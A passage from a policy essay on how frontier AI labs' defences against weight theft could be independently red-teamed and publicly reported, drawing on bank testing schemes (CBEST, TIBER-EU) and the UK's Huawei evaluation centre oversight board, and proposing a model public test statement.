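The Bank of England publishes anonymised lessons from CBEST, with comments from the NCSC. In 13 assessments in 2025, testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. They found passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, helpdesks that barely checked who was calling, and development systems that weren't properly separated from live ones. But when the firms assessed their own threat intelligence, they scored it above target in every category.

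Highly capable states were among the attackers the testers imitated most often. The testers evidently didn't need a state's best methods to get in, so the results are better evidence of basic weaknesses than of how firms would fare against an OC5 operation.

CBEST and TIBER-EU fall short of OC5 partly because of the limits on time, staffing and bribery described earlier. Their scenarios also mostly copy known attacks. CBEST may leave out physical break-ins, and testers may have to stop where a real attacker would start destroying things.

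CBEST partly makes up for these limits by having testers estimate what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. A lab's testers could make a similar estimate for an OC5 attacker, but they would be guessing about methods they had never seen.

An intelligence agency could improve the guess by doing part of the research company's job. TIBER-EU already encourages national intelligence agencies to review a general report on threats to the financial sector. For a lab, the NSA or the NCSC could write the scenarios and leave the attack to a private team. The agency's staff would never enter the lab's network, so they wouldn't come across its unreleased models or any new flaws.

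This arrangement would make the tests more realistic, but the private team still wouldn't have the agency's zero-days. The agency might also leave out a method it uses itself, since describing it would help the lab, and perhaps others, block it.

### Research centres and national laboratories

In the United States, federally funded research and development centres sit between private firms and spy agencies. They work mainly for the government, but universities, non-profits or companies run them. Federal rules give them unusual access to sensitive government and company data. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with ordinary firms for federal contracts. RAND and the non-profit MITRE each run several.

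Many staff at these centres hold security clearances, so an agency could brief them on real attackers. Some centres also have relevant experience. The Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories, for example, has run a red team since the 1990s.

A national laboratory could also run attacks on a replica that would be too risky to run on the original. In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it malicious commands. A laboratory with a small copy of a training cluster could find out whether a risky attack would reach the weights or only crash the machines. It would still need to test the real network to learn whether an intruder could get far enough to launch the attack.

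These centres are less independent of the labs than their legal status suggests. Los Alamos, another of the Energy Department's laboratories, agreed in 2025 to run an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. Jason Matheny served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board while he was running RAND. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest.

Research centres can lose secrets too. In 2024 MITRE disclosed that state hackers had entered one of its research networks through flaws in Ivanti products. Intruders also got into CISA through Ivanti products.

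### Civilian institutes and allied agencies

A test of a lab also needs somebody to do the regulator's job of setting the scope, approving the testers and checking the repairs. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are obvious candidates, because both understand AI and neither is an intelligence agency. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the US government to build CAISI into its central testing body. OpenAI has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to stop a release.

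The Bank of England can order a bank to take a test, but CAISI and the British institute have no such power over AI labs and depend on their goodwill to see unreleased models. An institute that embarrassed a lab over its security might lose that access. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wants them to invest in Britain.

Giving an institute more power to punish labs might lead them to hide weaknesses from it. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank during a test. A similar separation would matter at CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June.

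An ally's agency could give a second opinion. In the earlier example, a lab that passed one good test still had a 64 per cent chance of being vulnerable. If another equally good team also found nothing, and the two teams' chances of success were independent, that chance would fall to about 26 per cent. But British and American agencies share intelligence and methods, so they would probably miss some of the same things. France's or Germany's agencies might notice different weaknesses, but Washington would be less likely to give them access to an American lab.

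An ally could instead watch the test. When a European test crosses borders, one country's authority leads while others participate or observe. Observers receive at least the scope, a summary of the test, the repair plan and the attestation. A British official with the same documents from an American test could tell the British government whether the test was serious, without learning how to repeat the attack.

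| Assessor | Can it imitate a state? | What may it attack? | What is its interest in the result? | What can it tell outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private team under a regulator | The hacking in most OC4 operations, at best | Whatever the lab and its suppliers allow | The lab pays it, unless the rules change | The regulator can confirm that the test met the rules |
| Research centre or national laboratory | Somewhat better, with secret intelligence | The same, plus replicas | It depends on government, and may work with labs | A summary, if its findings are classified |
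| Civilian institute | Not without borrowed testers | Only what labs volunteer | It needs the labs' cooperation | Probably the most, if its government lets it publish |
| Allied agency | Quite well, if it is also a spy agency | What the lab and Washington allow | It may want to keep flaws for its own spying | Mainly reassurance for its own country |

### Who should choose and pay the testers?

In both CBEST and TIBER-EU, the firm under test chooses and pays the companies that test it. The European test manager can block testers who don't meet the standards but doesn't recommend any. Both schemes encourage firms to change testers for each test, and the Bank of England says regulators will ask for reasons when a firm keeps the same ones. EU law lets some firms use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for at least every third test, and the largest banks must always hire outsiders.

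An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Between 2009 and 2011, economists including Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half the factories in the study. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

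The economists made several changes at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the effect. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a red team's failure to find a way in. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to let labs choose their own testers.

Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random and has given more detail than the other big developers on how to keep them independent. Google prefers annual audits by established audit firms. These audits would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a lab with a weak security policy could pass by following it. Meta's proposals don't mention outside audits.

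Random assignment would work badly if few firms qualified. SpecterOps already tests OpenAI, and Irregular works for several labs, so conflict-of-interest rules as strict as the European ones might exclude some of the best testers. A government could enlarge the pool by paying national laboratories to join.

### The labs' planned standards body

The labs may create their own standards body to oversee tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the plan on 15 September. The plan grew out of a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work would need top talent and a lot of computing power.

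The planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but most who deal with the public must join it, and a government agency supervises it. Even so, FINRA's own 2009 review of Bernard Madoff's fraud concluded that its examiners had come across warning signs they should have pursued.

By early November, Google was proposing a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which would also combine industry money with government supervision. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, developers would certify their own models to the organization before releasing any that were significantly more capable. This looks like a version of Hassabis's idea with less outside testing. At the White House on 29 September, the labs had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen,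 2026) reported on 2 December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

As its founders have described it, the standards body would test models, not the labs' defences. If it took on security too, the three labs would help write the standard, pay the testers and judge their own test results. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, has accused the dominant American labs of using safety as cover for a "cartel". Rivalry might keep the labs honest about each other, but all three would suffer if the public learned that a leading lab was easy to steal from. The body would be more credible if labs couldn't leave and a government agency chose the testers.

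### Amodei's call for compulsory audits

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress go further and require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the labs. VandeHei and Allen report that he would also let the government block the training or release of a model, and would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

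Compulsory audits would stop labs from refusing to take part or dropping out after a bad result. Embedded evaluators could also notice things that a visiting team would miss, such as an emergency login that engineers never deleted. But an evaluator who studies models may know little about network security, so the law would need to require security testers as well. They might be able to work during the waiting period, although European bank tests involve an attack of at least 12 weeks, which would fit only if the wait was close to 90 days.

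David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs could afford the fixed costs and small developers couldn't. His objection is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, but weaker for security tests, which Congress could limit to companies whose models a foreign state would most want to steal. The EU similarly excuses financial firms for which such a test isn't justified.

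### Does a mixed team add up everyone's weaknesses?

Each member added to a team is another place from which the findings could leak. If a regulator, an intelligence agency, a research company, a red team and an allied observer each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the full findings, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). One member's mistake can also affect the others' work. If the intelligence agency left an important attack method out of its scenarios, even excellent testers might never try it.

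A mixed team might also make responsibility unclear. If a foreign service stole the weights a month after the lab passed the test, the testers could blame the scenarios, the agency could blame the testers, and both could say the lab had kept them away from the system that was breached, while the regulator could say it had only checked the procedure.

The bank schemes reduce these problems by limiting what each party knows and writing down what it must do. In the example, the chance of a leak would fall to about 10 per cent if only the red team and the research company held the full details. TIBER-EU makes the tested firm responsible for running the test and managing its risks. The testers log every action, so an omitted finding would be easier to spot.

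In a lab test, one outside body, rather than the lab, should sign the conclusion and take responsibility for it. A bank can reasonably take responsibility for its own test because a regulator has power over it. A frontier lab has no such regulator, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the lab. The signed conclusion should include a list of who tested what and which attacks nobody tried.

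With these safeguards, a mixed team can be more honest than any of its members alone, because hiding a finding would usually require several of them to cooperate. It can also combine a private firm's testers with an agency's intelligence. But adding members doesn't help with methods that none of them may use, such as bribing an engineer.

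## How can a classified result give the public usable assurance?

A mixed team may learn exactly how well a lab protects its weights while everyone else remains unsure. Banerjee and Aarne would have the government classify its test results because a full account would help attackers. Even if the testers failed, an attacker could learn what to skip from a list of everything they tried. The public would therefore get a summary it couldn't check against the evidence.

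Britain had much the same problem with Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment is widely used in British telephone and internet networks. For years a government-led board published an annual verdict on tests it couldn't fully describe. These verdicts are the closest precedent for a public verdict on a lab, although the testers examined products Huawei sold and didn't try to break into Huawei itself.

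### A test centre that Huawei owned

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telecoms infrastructure, signed a contract with Huawei for a major upgrade. British intelligence worried that the Chinese state might use flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010. The centre's staff searched Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses. They held the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and their first director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed everyone in it.

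The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of members of parliament who can see secret material, criticised this arrangement in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. It doubted that "a self-policing arrangement" could provide enough assurance, or that anyone would believe it did, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

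After the UK Government agreed to a review, Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, kept the Centre's staff as Huawei employees (UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013). As employees they could see all of Huawei's code, whereas its confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. Darroch recommended a new oversight board instead of moving the staff out of Huawei.

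A senior GCHQ official chaired the board and had the final say in any dispute. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and government departments, BT and Vodafone also had seats. GCHQ reviewed the centre's technical competence every year. The government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether the centre worked independently of Huawei's headquarters. They didn't assess its technical work or whether the arrangement made sense. So only GCHQ could vouch for the technical work, and GCHQ also led the government's dealings with Huawei.

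The board reported each year to the National Security Adviser, who was supposed to pass on its assurance to ministers, Parliament and the public.

### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board gave its first verdict in its *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), using the key phrase "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated the phrase in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). It gave a worse verdict in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) and largely kept it in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) and *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It changed the wording again in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

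| Year | Verdict on the risk | Verdict on Huawei's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | The centre met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" | In 2015, "starting to show benefits" |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that all risks have been sufficiently mitigated | "Disappointing" |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance that all risks can be sufficiently mitigated in the long term | "No material progress" |
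| 2020 | The same, though networks were not necessarily more vulnerable than a year earlier | "Limited progress" |
| 2021 | No stated level of assurance | Progress on individual problems, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

The early wording was easy to misread. The board had concluded only that the centre did its job, which is a weaker claim than saying the equipment was safe. But The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015) described the verdict as a clean bill of health.

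The main reason for the 2018 verdict was that the centre couldn't be sure it had examined the right software. Programmers write software as source code, and a build process turns it into the binary code that machines run. The centre had read Huawei's source code but couldn't reliably turn it into the same binary code that was running in British networks. Testers at an AI lab would face a similar doubt if they attacked a copy of its training cluster and nobody could show that the copy matched the original.

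The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2018 that it had already described this problem in the previous year's report and warned that it limited any assurance. But the 2017 report's conclusion still used the words "sufficiently mitigated", so anyone who read only the conclusion learned about the problem a year late.

The verdict got worse while the centre's own work remained good. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board called their expertise world-class and took the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. "Limited assurance" here described poor engineering that skilled people had examined closely, but it could also describe good engineering examined in a hurry. The board's terms of reference don't define levels of assurance that would let a reader tell which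 was meant.

In 2021 readers had to work out the level of assurance themselves. The report said the NCSC expected to be able to provide "improved technical assurance" if a new telecoms security law worked as intended, which suggests the assurance was still limited.

### What the public and the operators did with the verdicts

The board repeatedly decided that it didn't need a confidential annex, so the public could read its full analysis. The individual flaws went separately to the operators. In 2019 the board published the types of flaw the centre had found, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, because it thought readers needed them to understand why it had lowered its assurance. A body that tested AI labs could likewise publish the types of weakness it found while keeping their exact locations secret.

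Operators didn't always act on the centre's work. In 2013 only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment were using that work. One operator later installed a messaging system despite problems the centre had found. The operator was expected to upgrade to a version the centre could check, but hadn't done so by the 2018 report.

Pressure from the board worked better on an outdated operating system in Huawei's equipment. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52 per cent of the affected circuit boards, and another 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year.

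Journalists tended to make cautious verdicts sound more certain. In 2019 the board wrote that the NCSC did not believe the flaws resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Li and Soo, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that it had ruled this out. A year later the board could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks were manageable, but Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported that it had found all perceived risks manageable. The law firm Skadden drew a gloomier conclusion in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), which treated the 2019 verdict as support for American officials' concerns about the company.

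In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. It made the decision without input from the oversight board, after new American sanctions that the NCSC feared would make some Huawei products too hard to check.

### Other people who can see the secrets

Legislators with access to secrets can question officials in a way the public can't. The Cabinet Office first told the Intelligence and Security Committee that the government could not have blocked Huawei's involvement. It later acknowledged that the powers existed and that officials had feared the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using them. The committee also found that officials hadn't told ministers until a year after BT signed its contract with Huawei.

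The committee's published report replaces secret passages with asterisks, and one of its conclusions is entirely asterisks. American legislators face similar limits. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would stun Americans, but he couldn't explain what he meant. The public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. By contrast, Senator Warner's remark about Mythos was vivid, but it was second-hand, and an official soon gave a milder account.

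An inspector general could compare an agency's public statement about a lab with the classified file. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published a redacted report that found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. American inspectors general also rate their own agencies' information security every year on a five-level scale, which shows that a rating can be public even when the weaknesses behind it are secret. But an inspector general has no broad authority over a private lab, and couldn't easily tell whether the testers had overlooked something.

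Other organisations can learn what to fix from anonymised case reports like the ones CISA publishes. The reports also show that the tester is willing to publish embarrassing results, but a customer can't use them to find out whether a particular lab is secure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes unclassified totals from its mock attacks without naming the plants that did badly. With more than 50 nuclear sites, the totals don't reveal which ones those were, but if there were only five labs, people would soon start guessing which had done badly.

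### Grading how hard the assessor looked

A public verdict would be easier to interpret if assessors used a common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for independent audits of frontier labs. The audits would cover information security and model safety.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What could still escape notice |
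|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks or a few months, with access to one AI system and a little private information | Gaps between the lab's documents and its practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems in systems the assessor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
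| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years of monitoring, with authority to examine any system or decision | Tampered hardware, and extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading labs. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain from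 more auditing.

The levels grade how strong the evidence is, not how secure the lab is, so an assessor could have high assurance that a lab's security is terrible. The Huawei centre had access to source code, cleared staff and years of experience, so its evidence might have rated close to AAL-3 even though its verdict was unfavourable. Unfortunately, AAL-1 is also labelled "limited assurance", a term the British board used to mean something quite different.

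The levels also don't describe the attacker. They mostly reflect how well an assessor could catch a careless or dishonest lab. A lab might hide nothing from its assessors for years and still have testers who are no more capable than a criminal gang. A useful public statement therefore needs to give separate accounts of the simulated attacker's strength, the quality of the evidence and the result.

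### A model statement

Here is what such a statement might look like for an imaginary lab.

> **Result of a test of Lab X's security against weight theft, published 1 March 2028.** From 1 March to 31 August 2027, 14 testers from two private firms tried to copy a marked file from the servers that hold Lab X's most capable model. They imitated the hacking in an OC4 operation, using intelligence from a national agency. Nobody tested an OC5 attack. The test covered the lab's office network and one of its three data centres. It left out the lab's cloud suppliers, tampered hardware, and the bribery or coercion of staff. The testers started with an engineer's login and could read the lab's code. We rate our evidence as AAL-2. The testers reached the file once. The lab closed that route, and a second attempt failed. Two serious findings remain open. The lab has agreed to fix one by 30 June 2028 but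 can't fix the other before this statement expires. The statement expires on 31 August 2028, or earlier if the lab moves the model. The lab asked us to delete two sentences from our draft, and we deleted one. The director of the institute that oversaw the test has signed this statement, as has an inspector who has read the full report and considers this summary fair.

Each item tells a reader something that a vaguer version could hide.

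| Item | What a reader can infer | Vaguer version | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking at OC4 | The lab might still fall to a top-priority state operation or a recruited insider | "A sophisticated adversary" | The testers imitated a criminal gang |
| One of three data centres | The other two may be weaker | "Critical systems" | The lab picked its best-defended site |
| A login and the code | The result doesn't show how hard it is to steal a login | "Realistic conditions" | The testers never got in, so nobody tested the inner defences |
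| The dates | The evidence was already six months old on publication | "Recent testing" | The lab has since moved its weights |
| Two open findings | The lab still has serious weaknesses | "The lab has addressed all key findings" | The lab decided which findings were key |
| The signatures | Two identifiable people are answerable for mistakes | "Independent experts" | The lab chose and paid them |

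Readers also need to know something about the testers, such as how many there were, because, as the earlier example showed, a clean result is worth less when the testers are weak. Fourteen people working for six months amount to seven person-years, compared with about 100 for RAND's OC4 operation. Readers who knew this could ask whether AI agents made up the difference, and might accept that they made up much of it.

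The statement would give an attacker some help by revealing that testers once reached the file and that serious weaknesses remain. But a capable intelligence service would probably assume both anyway, and it still wouldn't know which product was flawed or which alarm had failed. The wording needs care, because mentioning that the second finding needed new hardware would have shown an attacker where to look.

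Labs will sometimes want to redact more than security requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes over redactions to arbitration and having the auditor attest that any public summary is fair. The institute could also publish a cryptographic hash of each page of the full report. If the government declassified some of the pages years later, anyone could use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten them.

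### The silence problem

Suppose everyone knows that an agency tests five labs a year and publishes only the passes. If it publishes three passes, anyone can work out which two labs failed, including a foreign intelligence service, which then knows where to concentrate its efforts.

People can infer less from a lab's silence if they don't know which labs took a test. Suppose 30 of 100 labs take a test, half of them fail, and the 15 that pass publish their results. Of the 85 silent labs, 15 failed and 70 never took the test, so a silent lab has about an 18 per cent chance of having failed. Secret testing therefore protects the labs that do badly. The United States may already be in roughly this position, because the president's June memorandum allows joint exercises that nobody has to announce.

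If results came in grades and labs were free to publish them, market pressure might solve part of the problem. The lab with the best grade would publish it. The lab with the second-best grade would then publish too, so that nobody assumed its grade was worse, and so on until only the lab with the worst grade was silent. Classification prevents this because a lab with a bad grade can claim that the government won't let it publish.

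The remedy is to settle the timing and format of the public statement before the test begins. Every lab that took a test would get a statement six months after the test ended, with the same items in the same order, whether the lab had passed or failed. Until then, the lack of a statement wouldn't reveal the result, because every lab would have to wait. Labs could use the time for repairs. The statement would have to come out on the agreed date even if some weaknesses remained, since a postponement would reveal that something was wrong. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results, which would stop an assessor from redefining a failure as a pass.

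The Huawei board reported every year, so readers could notice when its wording changed. It published its 2020 report in September, six months later in the year than the 2019 one, and explained that the pandemic and work on the American sanctions had caused the delay. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected bad news. But the board never adopted a fixed format, so readers couldn't be sure what it meant when the words "limited assurance" disappeared in 2021.

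### Pressure to reassure, and who could object

Officials may want to sound reassuring even when they have little evidence. In November 2011 the Cabinet Office told the British committee that the measures for managing Huawei, chiefly the centre, "work very well". Huawei didn't start releasing some of the code the centre needed for a full assessment until March 2012.

The British board's worse verdict in 2018 is encouraging because it was inconvenient at home. The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) pointed out that BT's network relied heavily on Huawei equipment. However, Huawei was a foreign company that Britain's closest ally distrusted. An American agency judging an American lab would probably feel more pressure to be lenient, because the White House wants the country's labs to stay ahead of China. The agency's own interests, such as keeping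 a flaw secret, could also distort its statement.

Huawei's seat on the board made the negative findings more convincing, because the members agreed on the reports unanimously and so Huawei's own executives accepted the criticism. But the need for agreement may have softened the language, and outsiders can't tell whether it did because nobody published a dissent. BT and Vodafone were poorly placed to object, since both had bought Huawei's equipment.

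In its 2021 report, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. A regular public report lets officials raise such problems before they become scandals.

The private testers would be the first to know if the public statement about a lab test was misleading, but their contract and secrecy law would normally stop them from speaking. The test agreement should let them add a short dissent to the statement. The full report should also go to a legislative committee with security clearances, whose members don't work for the agency. These safeguards matter because a theft that proved the statement false might never become public.

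Anyone who corrected a false public statement by leaking the classified report could go to prison. American law gives intelligence staff some protection if they complain to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. The inspector general or committee would then need a way to warn the public without revealing the evidence. The test's rules could let either publish one agreed sentence at any time: "We have read the full report, and the public statement is not a fair summary of it."
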